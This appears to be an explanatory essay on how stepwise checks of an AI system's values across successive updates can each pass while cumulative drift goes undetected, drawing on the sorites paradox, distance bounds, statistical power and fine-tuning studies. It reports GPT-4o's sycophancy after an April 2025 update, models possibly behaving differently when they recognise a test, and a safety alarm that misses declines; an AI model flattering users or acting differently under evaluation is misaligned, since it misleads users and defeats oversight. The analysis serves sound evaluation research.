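# When every update preserves an AI system's values but the whole series does not

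## What is being judged, and why passing every step may not settle it

Developers usually keep changing an AI system after its first release. They train the language model further, extend what it remembers about its users, or rewrite its instructions, then replace the old version with the new one. An update chain is a series of such versions, M0, M1, M2, ..., Mn, each made by changing the one before. Before a release, a developer or outside auditor may check whether the new version still has the previous version's values. "Values" here means the system's lasting tendencies to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others, as far as tests can show them. Using the word does not imply that the system wants or feels anything. Every version in a chain can pass this check even though the last version differs greatly from the first. This is partly because small differences can add up, and partly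 because "the same values" is a vague term, of the kind that gives rise to the ancient sorites paradox.

### Updates and tests

Further training, new standing instructions and changes to memory all count as updates to an AI system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. In the year after the model's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, in which the model learns from examples of ideal responses and then receives rewards for responses that rate well on signals such as correctness, safety and user approval. Engineers often test many minor adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate update. When the April 2025 update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please, OpenAI first changed the system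 prompt, the standing instructions supplied with every conversation, and then restored the earlier version of the model. The company also saw cases in which the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse.

Users may not know that an update has happened. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider changes how it delivers a model, from product drift, where it replaces or removes the model behind a name that customers keep using. Either way, an earlier audit no longer describes the system in use, and users can't tell this from the audit result.

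What counts as one version also needs to be defined carefully. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) treats a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its sampling settings and whether reasoning is on or off as a single package. Kaplan trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a copy whose training advice was three-quarters harmful answered questions about self-interest no differently from a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the first copy gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than the second. An operator who switches reasoning off to save money may therefore have made a large update.

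Researchers can look for such tendencies in a model's internal activations, but outside evaluators can't access those of closed models. The common method is to ask questions and score the answers. Kaplan asks 30 questions on a theme, such as whether the model accepts being stopped by its operator, with six wordings of each, and the score is the share of acceptable answers. Drift is the difference in score between two versions. For a model that gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, the smallest drift this design could reliably detect is about 3 points. Halving that threshold takes four times as many questions, so detecting a drift of 1 point would take about nine times as many, or roughly 270. The answers of a model near 63% vary more, so the same 30 questions could detect only drifts of about 8 to 11 points or larger.

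A score also covers only what the test measures. OpenAI's evaluations before the April 2025 release generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. Kaplan found no sign that this shaped his results but could not rule it out.

A stepwise check applies a test of this sort to a new version and the version just before it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, includes a simple one. The developer gives consecutive versions t and t+1 the same requests and estimates how often they choose different outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or escalating the request:

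$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x. A positive D doesn't necessarily mean something went wrong, since an update may correct errors. D also doesn't capture changes in what an answer contains, and it can differ from the change in an overall score. If an update turns 5% of cases from candid to evasive and another 4% from evasive to candid, D is 9%, but the score falls by only one point. Whether a change is "small" therefore depends on the measure.

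### An invented chain of forty updates

In a simplified, hypothetical case, a developer tests one value: whether a model tells users unwelcome truths, such as that their business plan will lose money. M0 does so in 95% of test cases. Each update lowers the score by one point, so M1 scores 94%, M2 93%, and M40 55%. An update passes the stepwise check if its score is within two points of the previous version's, so all forty updates pass.

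A direct comparison tests a later version against a much earlier one, the reference version, and skips those between. Here the reference version is M0. Suppose informed judges agree that a version up to 8 points from M0 clearly has the same values and that one 16 or more points away clearly does not, but they cannot say whether one 9 to 15 points away does.

| Versions | Score | Gap from M0 | Stepwise check | Direct comparison with M0 |
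|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 to M8 | 94% to 87% | 1 to 8 points | All pass | Clearly the same values |
| M9 to M15 | 86% to 80% | 9 to 15 points | All pass | Unclear |
| M16 to M40 | 79% to 55% | 16 to 40 points | All pass | Clearly not the same values |

M9 to M15 are borderline versions, meaning it is unclear whether they still have the original values. The example gives this band exact edges for convenience, though real judges would probably find the edges blurred too. The example also treats the scores as exact. Kaplan's figures suggest that a real test of modest size would often miss a one-point fall, but the problem would remain even with a perfect test. The example uses a steady fall because that is the easiest pattern to follow, but real changes can cancel one another or come in jumps.

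### Why "close enough" does not carry over

Three properties of relations explain the mismatch in the table. A relation is reflexive if it holds between each thing and itself. It is symmetric if, whenever it holds between A and B, it also holds between B and A. It is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Was born in the same year as" has all three properties. "Lives within a mile of" is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, because someone at the middle of a straight two-mile road lives within a mile of the people at both ends, who live two miles apart.

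Identity has all three. *Identity & identities* describes it as the relation that each thing has to itself and to no other thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* explains that its transitivity follows from a more basic principle, Leibniz's Law, which states that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Suppose that A is identical to B and B is identical to C. Whatever is true of B is then true of C, and since A is identical to B, A is also identical to C.

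M0 and M1 differ in their weights or instructions, so nobody claims that they are identical in this sense, only that they are the same in one respect. Whether sameness in a respect is transitive depends on how strictly it is defined. Having exactly the same score is transitive, but having a score within two points is not. For example, M0 and M2 are within two points of each other, and so are M2 and M4, but M0 and M4 are four points apart. With a wider margin, the same failure takes more updates to appear. If judges apply the 8-point standard to every pair, M8 clearly has the same values as M0, and M16 clearly has the same values as M8, but M16 clearly does not have the same values as M0.

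van Rooij (2011), in *Vagueness, Tolerance and Non-Transitive Entailment*, gives the general form. Let f(x) be the measured quantity and ε a fixed margin. The relation |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ε is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive. He takes an illustration from R. Duncan Luce, who pointed out in 1956 that a coffee drinker may be indifferent between 100 and 101 grains of sugar, between 101 and 102, and so on up to 5,000, without being indifferent between 100 and 5,000. The opposite relation is better behaved. If one version scores more than ε above a second, and the second more than ε above a third, the first must score more than ε above the third. Clear falls in the same direction carry over along a chain, then, while passes do not.

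Comparing systems by level instead of by distance can restore transitivity. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) proposes rules for when a retrained AI system is still the same system. It must have the same function, requirements and level of trustworthiness. He uses equal levels because, as he notes, comparisons by distance easily violate transitivity. In his toy example, accuracy of at least 90% is the top level, accuracy from 70% up to 90% is the middle, and anything lower is the bottom.

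The drawback of those cut-offs is that they separate M5 from M6, whose invented scores differ by only one point (90% and 89%), but group M6 with M25, whose scores differ by 19 points. A developer can stipulate such cut-offs, and for some purposes may have to, but an everyday description such as "candid" or "has the original values" seems to have no sharp cut-off.

### The sorites paradox

Words without clear edges give rise to the sorites paradox, an argument that reaches a false conclusion from a true start by many steps that each look harmless. The name comes from the Greek *soros*, "heap", and the first version usually goes to the credit of Eubulides, a philosopher of the 4th century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets out the conditional form, which in outline runs:

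- One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
- If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
- If two grains do not make a heap, then three do not.
- And so on, up to: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then a million do not.
- Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which takes one from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Three conditions produce the paradox: an ordered series along the dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbours that differ only very slightly, and a word that is true of the first member and false of the last. The invented update chain meets all three, so the same argument is available for it:

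- M0 has the original values.
- If M0 has the original values, then M1 has them.
- If M1 has the original values, then M2 has them.
- And so on, up to: if M39 has the original values, then M40 has them.
- Therefore M40 has the original values.

That conclusion contradicts the direct comparison, which puts M40 far outside the unclear band. The forty conditionals are attractive because of the tolerance principle, the claim that a small enough change can never determine whether a vague term applies. One point on a candour test looks like such a change. The argument also works in reverse. M40 lacks the original values; if M40 lacks them, so does M39; and after forty such steps, M0 lacks its own original values. An auditor cannot avoid the problem by erring on the side of caution, because the same small steps lead to an absurd conclusion in both directions.

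In one variant, which philosophers call the forced march, a competent speaker goes through the series one case at a time and must give a verdict on each. A release reviewer is in a similar position. After approving M11, the reviewer seems bound to approve M12, which is hardly different, and no new reason to refuse appears at any step.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four broad ways to resist. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held that logic does not apply to vague language at all. For a developer this would mean dropping the phrase "has the original values" from release decisions and speaking only of scores, though someone would still have to decide which scores are acceptable. A more common reply rejects a premise. M0 has the original values by definition, so the fault must lie among the forty conditionals, and whoever takes this line owes an explanation of how so small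 an update could matter. (Some theorists think that one conditional is false and nobody can know which; others think that the boundary is unsettled.)

One can also question the reasoning itself. Van Rooij keeps the tolerance principle but rejects the assumption that valid steps can always be chained into a valid longer argument. The most drastic response is to accept the paradox and conclude that the vague term is incoherent or applies to nothing. A developer who took that view could not coherently certify that any version, including M0, has the original values.

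### Two questions that sound alike

There are two arguments to answer, and the fact that "close enough" is not transitive answers at most one of them. *Almost Identical with Itself* (Saario 2020) separates the standard sorites, which concerns a predicate such as "heap", from a less familiar one that concerns the relation of identity. In an update chain, the relational argument is that M0 has the same values as M1, M1 has the same values as M2, and so on, so M0 has the same values as M40. If "the same values" means "values within a set margin", this argument fails because the relation is not transitive.

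The argument about M40 in the previous section concerns a property, having the original values. It uses modus ponens throughout and does not rely on closeness being transitive, so the point about transitivity does not refute it. A bridging principle that van Rooij labels (P) connects closeness to the property: if x has the property, and x and y do not noticeably differ in the relevant respect, then y has the property too. A stepwise check can at best show that two neighbouring versions do not noticeably differ. To conclude that the new version still has the original values, a reviewer also needs (P), which no test result provides.

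Someone might answer that a relation counts as sameness only if it carries the property from one step to the next. Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, argues along these lines about appearances. If two things look the same and one looks red, then so does the other. For truisms like this to hold, she argues, looking the same must be transitive, contrary to what most philosophers have thought. One can read "has the same values as" equally strictly, so that any description of one version's values fits the other. The relation is then transitive, but a score within two points is no longer enough to establish it. Such a score establishes only a looser relation, which need not carry over from step to step.

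Saario, following Graham Priest, thinks the two arguments differ less deeply than they seem to, because identity between vague objects might itself be a matter of degree, and if so, one solution could work for both. Someone judging updates still has reason to keep the questions separate, because they require different evidence. An evaluator can check whether M12 has the same values as M11 with only those two versions, but to check whether it has the original values, they also need M0 or some record of what M0 was like.

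Putting the property question in terms of M0 also narrows the dispute. Each conditional becomes "if this version is close enough to M0, the next one is too." For the updates that lead to M1 through M8, this is plainly true because both versions are within 8 points of M0. From M16 onwards, the "if" part is plainly false, so the conditionals that start there can't show that the next version is close enough. These two groups account for 32 of the 40 conditionals. The argument depends on the other eight, which cover the updates that produce M9 to M16. Each of those updates lowers the score by one point, as do the other 32.

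## Working out how far small changes can add up

The stepwise check in the invented chain allows each update to move the score by up to two points, and the forty updates used only half of that allowance. If a reviewer knows only that every update passed, the last version's score could be as far as eighty points from the first's.

### The worst case

Write d(A, B) for the difference between versions A and B. To work as a distance, d can never be negative, must be zero between a version and itself, and must not depend on which version comes first. A detour must also never be shorter than the direct route, a condition that mathematicians call the triangle inequality:

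$$d(A, C) \leq d(A, B) + d(B, C)$$

Applying it at every link of the chain gives

$$d(M_0, M_n) \leq d(M_0, M_1) + d(M_1, M_2) + \dots + d(M_{n-1}, M_n) \leq n e$$

where e is the largest change that a single step may make. Forty steps of at most two points therefore allow a total of 80 points. The candour score could fall from 95% to 15% without one failed check. The step results alone don't support any smaller limit, because forty two-point falls in a row really would produce this outcome.

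The gap between two scores is a distance in this sense. So is the disagreement rate D from *RADE*, because if M0 and M2 choose different outcomes for a request, M1 must differ from at least one of them. KL divergence, a common measure of how far an update moves a model's output probabilities, can violate the triangle inequality. *MMLA* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that learn through memory, avoids this problem by converting a KL limit into a limit on total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two versions give to any set of actions. If KL divergence is at most κ, total variation is at most √(κ/2), and these limits can be added across updates. A KL limit of 0.0008 per update therefore allows a change of two percentage points per step, or up to 80 points after forty. The result also applies to only one history of events at a time, so a limit that holds during training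 may not hold in situations that never arose in training.

Adding up the limits on individual updates soon gives a total too large to be useful. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, ask the developer to declare in advance which inputs an update should affect. They test how often the new version makes a different decision on any other input, and certify the update if that rate is below a tolerance such as 5%. At 5% each, four updates (the length of the series they tried) could change at most 20% of decisions on inputs outside all the declarations. For twenty updates, the combined limit reaches 100%.

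### Three patterns over forty updates

The total change depends on how the individual changes relate to one another. If every update moves the score one point in the same direction, the gap after forty updates is 40 points.

In a random pattern, each update moves the score one point up or down with equal probability, whatever happened before. The average change is then zero, but the score still wanders. Because the changes are independent, their variances add, so the variance after n updates is n and the typical distance from the start is √n. For forty updates that is about 6.3 points. (A model that starts at 95% has little room to rise, so imagine one that starts at 70%.)

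In a correcting pattern, each update adds one new point of drift but also removes a tenth of the existing gap. If g is the gap after k updates, then

$$g_{k+1} = 0.9\,g_k + 1, \qquad g_k = 10\,(1 - 0.9^k)$$

The gap approaches 10 points and never exceeds it. At 10 points, the correction removes exactly as much as the update adds.

| Updates | Most the check allows | Steady | Random (typical) | Correcting |
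|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 6.3 | 9.9 |

The steady pattern depends on a cause that persists from one update to the next. For instance, a developer might reward user approval in every round of training when users approve less of answers that contain unwelcome truths. Each round then pushes the system towards less candour, and a check on each update limits how much candour it loses per update but not how much it loses in total.

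The random pattern assumes that updates have independent effects and no preferred direction. Neither assumption is safe when the same team trains each version on similar feedback. If 60% of the updates lower the score and 40% raise it, the average fall is 8 points after forty updates and 32 after 160, while the random scatter grows only from about 6 points to 12. Even without bias, the last of forty versions has about a 15% chance of being more than 8 points from M0, and the chance that at least one of the forty is that far away is about 31%.

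The correcting pattern assumes that someone measures the gap from M0 and acts on it. Comparing each version only with the one before does not measure the accumulated gap, so no one can correct it. The ceiling on the gap is the new drift per update divided by the share of the gap corrected. Two points of new drift instead of one would raise the ceiling from 10 points to 20, and a test that understated every gap by 3 points would raise it from 10 to 13. A correcting process can therefore settle outside the 8-point band in which M0's values clearly survive. To stay within 8 points at one point of drift per update, it would have to remove at least an eighth of the gap each time.

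### Differences too small to notice

Psychologists and economists studied small, unnoticed differences long before language models existed. In the 19th century, Gustav Fechner introduced the just noticeable difference, the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can recognise. Luce (1956) applied the idea to preferences in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. Economists generally assumed that indifference was transitive, but Luce worked out a theory in which it need not be, as with his coffee drinker.

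A semiorder is a relation such as "scores noticeably higher than", written ≻ here, that meets three conditions:

- No version is noticeably above itself.
- If A ≻ B and C ≻ D, then A ≻ D or C ≻ B.
- If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then for any version D, either A ≻ D or D ≻ C.

The last condition means that if there are two noticeable drops between A and C, no version can be too close to tell apart from both of them. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, uses a theorem that Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved: for a finite set of versions, the three conditions hold exactly when one can give each version a number u such that

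$$A \succ B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u(A) > u(B) + \delta$$

with the same threshold δ throughout. Any set of comparisons that meets the conditions therefore behaves like the two-point check. "No noticeable difference" means that neither version is noticeably above the other, and like closeness within two points, it isn't transitive.

Comparing two neighbouring versions with a third can reveal a difference that comparing them directly misses. M2 and M3 score 93% and 92%, which is too close for a direct comparison to separate them. M0, at 95%, is noticeably above M3 but not above M2, which shows that M2 and M3 differ. Van Rooij describes a stricter kind of sameness, which he traces to Nelson Goodman and Luce. Two things are the same in this sense only if no third thing separates them in this way. This relation is transitive, but no two versions from M0 to M40 meet it, so as a release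 standard it would reject every update.

Measuring against a common scale also restores transitivity. *Transitive indistinguishability and approximate measurement with standard finite ratio scale representations* (2006) gives axioms for approximate measurement, such as weighing to within 0.1 gram, in which "indistinguishable" is transitive. In effect, objects that fall between the same two marks on the scale count as equal. The drawback, as with Ferrario's levels of trustworthiness, is that two nearly equal objects can fall on opposite sides of a mark.

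Each update can pass a test for statistically significant change even when the series as a whole fails it. Suppose three versions each answer 1,000 independent questions and get 900, 880 and 860 right. At the usual 5% level, neither drop of 20 answers is significant (the p-values are about 0.15 and 0.18), but the drop of 40 is (about 0.006). A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference. With few enough questions, they would also be compatible with a large difference, so the result isn't good evidence that the difference is small.

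### What it costs to detect one point

A developer might hope to solve this by testing each update more carefully. The standard approximation for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of independent items that each version must answer:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The two z values come from the normal distribution. A two-sided 5% significance level, which accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none, gives 1.96. A power of 80%, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, gives 0.84. With these values, n is about 14,700 for a fall from 90% to 89%, but only about 200 for a fall from 90% to 80%. The one-point fall requires an n about 75 times as large because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

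This favours comparing versions that are far apart in the chain, where any accumulated gap is larger. It also means that a small test of consecutive versions can establish little. With 200 items per version, a real fall from 90% to 89% would produce a significant result only about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing has changed.

The formula assumes that the two versions answer separate sets of items. Giving both versions the same items usually requires far fewer of them, because most answers stay the same and only the changed ones affect the comparison. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) estimates that, in realistic cases, ignoring this overlap overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about √5, or 2.2. The number of items needed falls by the square of that factor, from 14,700 to roughly 2,900. This is probably part of why Kaplan's estimate for a one-point drift is so much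 lower, at about 270 questions in six wordings each. But rewordings of one question are not independent items, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Repeating the test for each update requires still more items. If each of forty updates has a 20% chance of hiding a fall that matters, the developer will probably miss some. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) divides an overall risk of wrong acceptance equally among the planned updates. An overall risk of 5% over forty updates leaves 0.125% for each. At that limit, the number of independent items needed to test for the fall from 90% to 89% rises to about 47,000 per version. The extra items make the verdict on each update more reliable but don't limit the total change.

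### When passing every step is enough

If M0 has a property and every update preserves it exactly, M40 has it too. This is realistic for some restrictions that software enforces outside the model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives examples such as a fixed list of permitted tools or a block on certain network connections, which an update must comply with whatever its other merits.

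Exact preservation is much harder to show for a model's behaviour, because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request. Usama and Qadir found that processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of a model's answers in open-ended chat, because of small numerical differences in the computation.

A weaker condition is enough if the reviewer fixes a safe region in advance, such as "candour within 8 points of M0", and requires every version to stay inside it. The limit on total change then doesn't grow with the number of updates. Lonkar proposes this kind of test for abilities that an AI agent must not lose as it modifies itself. Each candidate may score no more than a set margin below a fixed reference version. Each time the reference is replaced, the total possible drop grows by another margin. With a two-point margin and a new reference every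 ten updates, M40 could be 8 points below M0. With a new reference after every update, it could again be 80 points below. Lonkar's guarantees are mathematical and depend on fresh, representative test samples, and he has not tried the method on a real agent.

For some systems one can prove that a whole region is safe, without testing each version separately. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this for a network's parameters, or weights. They look for a connected set T of parameter settings, including the current one, in which every setting θ′ meets a fixed requirement:

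$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\phi(\theta', x, y)\,] \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T$$

Here φ measures failure on an input x with correct answer y, and δ is the highest average failure the requirement allows. In the experiments, φ is one minus accuracy on an earlier task.

In practice T is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The method carries these limits through the network layer by layer to find the worst output that any setting in the box could produce for each test example. An optimiser enlarges the box while trying to keep this worst case acceptable, and a final calculation checks the result. After that, developers may train on any data with any algorithm, as long as they move any parameter that goes outside its limits back to the nearest one. They protect several earlier tasks by using the overlap of those tasks' boxes.

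The guarantee covers only what the requirement φ specifies, however many updates take place and however much neighbouring versions differ. Two versions in the box can behave very differently in any respect that φ leaves out. The proof also concerns only average performance on inputs like those of the earlier task, and estimating that average leaves some statistical doubt. Under the paper's formula, 95% confidence with an allowance of one percentage point requires about 15,000 held-out examples.

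The systems in the experiments were far simpler than a chatbot. One was a small image network that learned handwritten digits two at a time. For photographs, later training changed only the classifier on top of a fixed network. For hate speech and sentiment, it changed only a single linear layer, which took as input fixed numerical representations of text from larger language models. The hate-speech classifier kept a guaranteed minimum accuracy on its original dataset while it learned from others, though this sometimes made it slightly less accurate on the new ones.

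Limits that keep a system safe can leave it little room to learn. In one digit experiment, average accuracy on the second task was only 20% with a standard box. It reached 73% when the researchers used some data from that task to choose which parameters to leave free and froze the other 82.5%. The worst-case limits also become looser in larger networks, which can leave the early layers with almost no freedom to change. None of the experiments certified all the parameters of a language model, or a value such as candour.

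Correcting each step towards a fixed target also gives a limit that doesn't grow, as the correcting pattern showed. Usama and Qadir reduced unintended changes three- to sevenfold in some kinds of update by also training the new version to reproduce the decisions of the version it would replace. That makes each step smaller, but if every update uses its predecessor as the target, small changes can still accumulate because nothing pulls the series back towards M0. Training each new version to reproduce M0's decisions would address the accumulated gap, at least on the inputs used for that training.

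### Changes that cancel in the score

All these limits apply only to the measured quantity. Suppose a developer averages two scores, one for candour and one for accepting an operator's instruction to stop. Over forty updates, candour falls from 95% to 55% and acceptance rises from 55% to 95%, while the average stays at 75% throughout. Every stepwise check passes with a difference of zero, and so does a direct comparison of M40 with M0, although both scores have moved by 40 points.

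Changes can also cancel within one score, as in the earlier example of candid and evasive answers. Usama and Qadir trained a Qwen model on medical questions and then tested it on other subjects. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of its answers had switched between right and wrong, with about 4.4% becoming right and 3.3% becoming wrong. The share of answers that changed was 9.9% when switches from one wrong answer to another were included. So many changes also make small differences in accuracy harder to detect. With 7.7% of answers switching between right and wrong, detecting a one-point change would take about 6,000 shared items, roughly twice the earlier figure for paired tests.

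A better distance for several values is the largest change in any one of them. It still obeys the triangle inequality, and a gain in one value can't offset a loss in another. The disagreement rate on individual requests detects changes that cancel out within a single value. However, testing each value separately produces more false alarms. With twenty independent tests at the 5% level, a model whose values had not changed would fail at least one about 64% of the time, so each test needs a stricter threshold and, to keep the same power, more items.

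## Checking what has happened in updated systems

Showing that small changes add up in a real system requires scores on the same test for several successive versions, with each score close to the one before and the last far from the first. Few published records contain such a series. Comparing only the versions before and after a single update can't distinguish a sudden change from the end of a gradual one. The closest match comes from an experiment in which researchers took a finished model and fine-tuned it several times in a row, training it further on narrower material each time.

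### Safety scores over five rounds of training

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model from Meta, first on medicine, then law, then computer code, using 5,000 examples of each. In an appendix they added finance and science. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with SafeAnchor, their method for protecting safety during training. After every round they scored the model's safety out of 100 by averaging its refusal rate on harmful requests, its truthfulness and its freedom from social bias. The reported scores are averages over five runs.

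| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fall | SafeAnchor | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | | 91.4 | |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 89.8 | 1.6 |
| Law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 87.1 | 2.7 |
| Code | 43.6 | 17.9 | 85.2 | 1.9 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 83.4 | 1.8 |
| Science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 81.6 | 1.8 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost 13.1 points in the first round alone. Any sensible stepwise check would have failed that update, so this half of the experiment shows a few large falls and is not a sorites case. The final score was between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six possible orders of medicine, law and code, so the order made little difference. The falls became smaller after the third round, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the refusal rate nearing its floor, not to any recovery.

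The SafeAnchor scores look much more like the invented chain. No round lowers the score by more than 2.7 points, so a stepwise check with a three-point margin would pass all five versions, yet the last is 9.8 points below the start. By the 8- and 16-point lines from the invented chain (which concerned a different value and a different scale), the first four versions clearly keep the original values and the fifth is borderline. At the same rate, a ninth round would leave the model more than 16 points below the start, but the experiment stopped at five. As with the invented one-point falls, a test of 200 prompts could easily miss any one of these falls.

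SafeAnchor uses two different reference versions. From 500 example answers, it first estimates which directions in the space of trainable parameters affect safe behaviour most. During training it removes most of each adjustment's component along those directions. It also adds a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on the examples, and this penalty refers to the previous version:

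$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}^{t} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{safe}}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{t-1}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_t(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here D_safe is the set of examples, and p_t gives the probabilities of the version after round t. After each round, an alarm compares the model's refusal rate, s_t, with that of the original model, s_0. If s_t is below 0.95 s_0, the model is trained for another 200 steps on data that includes the safety examples. The penalty's target changes every round, but the alarm always uses the original model's refusal rate, so it can detect a gradual decline.

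Even so, the average safety score fell to 85.2 after three rounds, below 86.8, which is 95% of its starting value, and was lower still after five. Yet the alarm had gone off in only three of the fifteen rounds that Guo and colleagues report (five runs of three rounds), and each time the extra training had brought the monitored score back above the threshold. This is probably because the alarm tracks only refusals of harmful requests, while the safety score also covers truthfulness and bias. (The appendix makes this explanation less certain, because it calculates the alarm's threshold from the starting safety score.) If the alarm does track only refusals, truthfulness or bias could get worse without setting it off.

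The experiment provides both stepwise and direct comparisons for one other quantity, the distance between the safety-relevant directions of two versions, scaled so that 0 means the same directions and a value near 1 means unrelated ones. Under SafeAnchor, the first three rounds moved these directions by 0.24, 0.27 and 0.29, a total of 0.80, but the direct distance from the first version to the last was only 0.38. The safety score fell in each of these rounds, so its overall drop equalled the sum of its steps. The same updates can therefore partly cancel on one measure while adding up fully on another.

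### The size of a step depends on where one checks

The large falls under ordinary fine-tuning are also made up of small ones. Each round took about 938 training steps, so a fall of 13.1 points averages about 0.014 points per step. A reviewer who tested the model after every step would probably notice no change after any of them. Whether a record shows a few large changes or many small ones therefore depends partly on how often somebody tests the model. A developer could split the failed medical update into seven releases that each pass, because each would lower the score by less than two points.

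Training rarely spreads the change so evenly. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of small Llama and Qwen models at intervals during training and asked them 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as immigration. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed. The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, raised the probability of a neutral stance by only one point and that of a supportive stance by 15.

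In the next stage, preference optimisation, the model learns to favour one of two answers. This usually changed its stances less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express almost the same values, so the model has little to learn from the contrast. They call the resulting shifts minimal, but many reviewers would disagree about one method, which raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 27 points. Preference optimisation could reshape the model's stances when it used artificial pairs of answers that differed in values. The content of the training data may therefore be a better guide to an update's likely effect than the amount of training. The 38-point change was an early jump within one training run, so it doesn't show that changes accumulate across releases.

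Testing early in a run can also mislead if the damage speeds up. Earlier research suggests that a model's safe behaviour depends on relatively few directions in the space of its weights. Training on an unrelated subject should start almost at right angles to those directions and so do little harm. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation of why it often does harm anyway. Let θ* be the starting weights, t the training time and g the gradient, or slope, of the training error at the start. Early in the run, the weights move by

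$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

The first term may have almost no component in the safety-relevant directions. The second term comes from the curvature of the training error, which turns the path as the weights change, and this term can point into those directions. If it does, movement along them grows with t². Harm grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If a run did 0.1 units of harm in its first 100 steps, the total would be 1.6 units after 200 steps and 8.1 after 300.

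The proof covers only a short initial stretch of a single run, and it assumes that the curvature turns the path towards the safety-relevant directions. It also assumes that the starting model is already ideal in the respect that matters, though Springer and colleagues say a weaker condition would be enough. They experimented on two small models and found that a few directions matter far more than the rest, but they did not track how harm grows over time. When training changed all the weights, datasets whose changes overlapped more with those directions generally did more damage, with one exception. The pattern was not clear for LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by training small add-on matrices, and which Guo and colleagues also used.

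Some of the SafeAnchor results fit this theory. If the safety-relevant directions shift as the model changes, a method that protects them has to keep finding them again. SafeAnchor does so after each round, and without this step the final score was 80.1 instead of 85.2. But under ordinary fine-tuning, the score fell by a total of 13.1, 29.9 and 47.8 points after one, two and three rounds. These losses are roughly proportional to the number of rounds, and far from proportional to its fourth power. This doesn't refute the theory, because each round was a complete run on a new subject and probably went well beyond what the proof covers. But it gives no reason to expect fourth-power growth from one update to the next.

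*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can pass every test of its answers and still behave very differently after one small update. It did not show that such models are common. Limiting the size of an update therefore cannot replace testing the updated version.

### Several changes in one release

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also went wrong in a single release. It combined several improvements, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have made the model sycophantic. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the combination had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

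OpenAI released these changes together rather than one after another, and the difference was plain within days. The case shows a failure of combination, which adding up the limits on individual changes, as one can for a chain, does not prevent. Suppose tests show that M0 with change a and M0 with change b are each within two points of M0. The version with both changes may still be more than four points away, because a may have removed whatever kept the effect of b small. Establishing the four-point limit would require testing what b does once a is in place.

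The obvious remedy is to test the combined version, which OpenAI did. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy, so comparing the new version with a much older one on the same tests would probably have missed the problem too. For the same reason, the tests could not show whether earlier updates had already moved the model in the same direction.

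### A month of chatbot judgements

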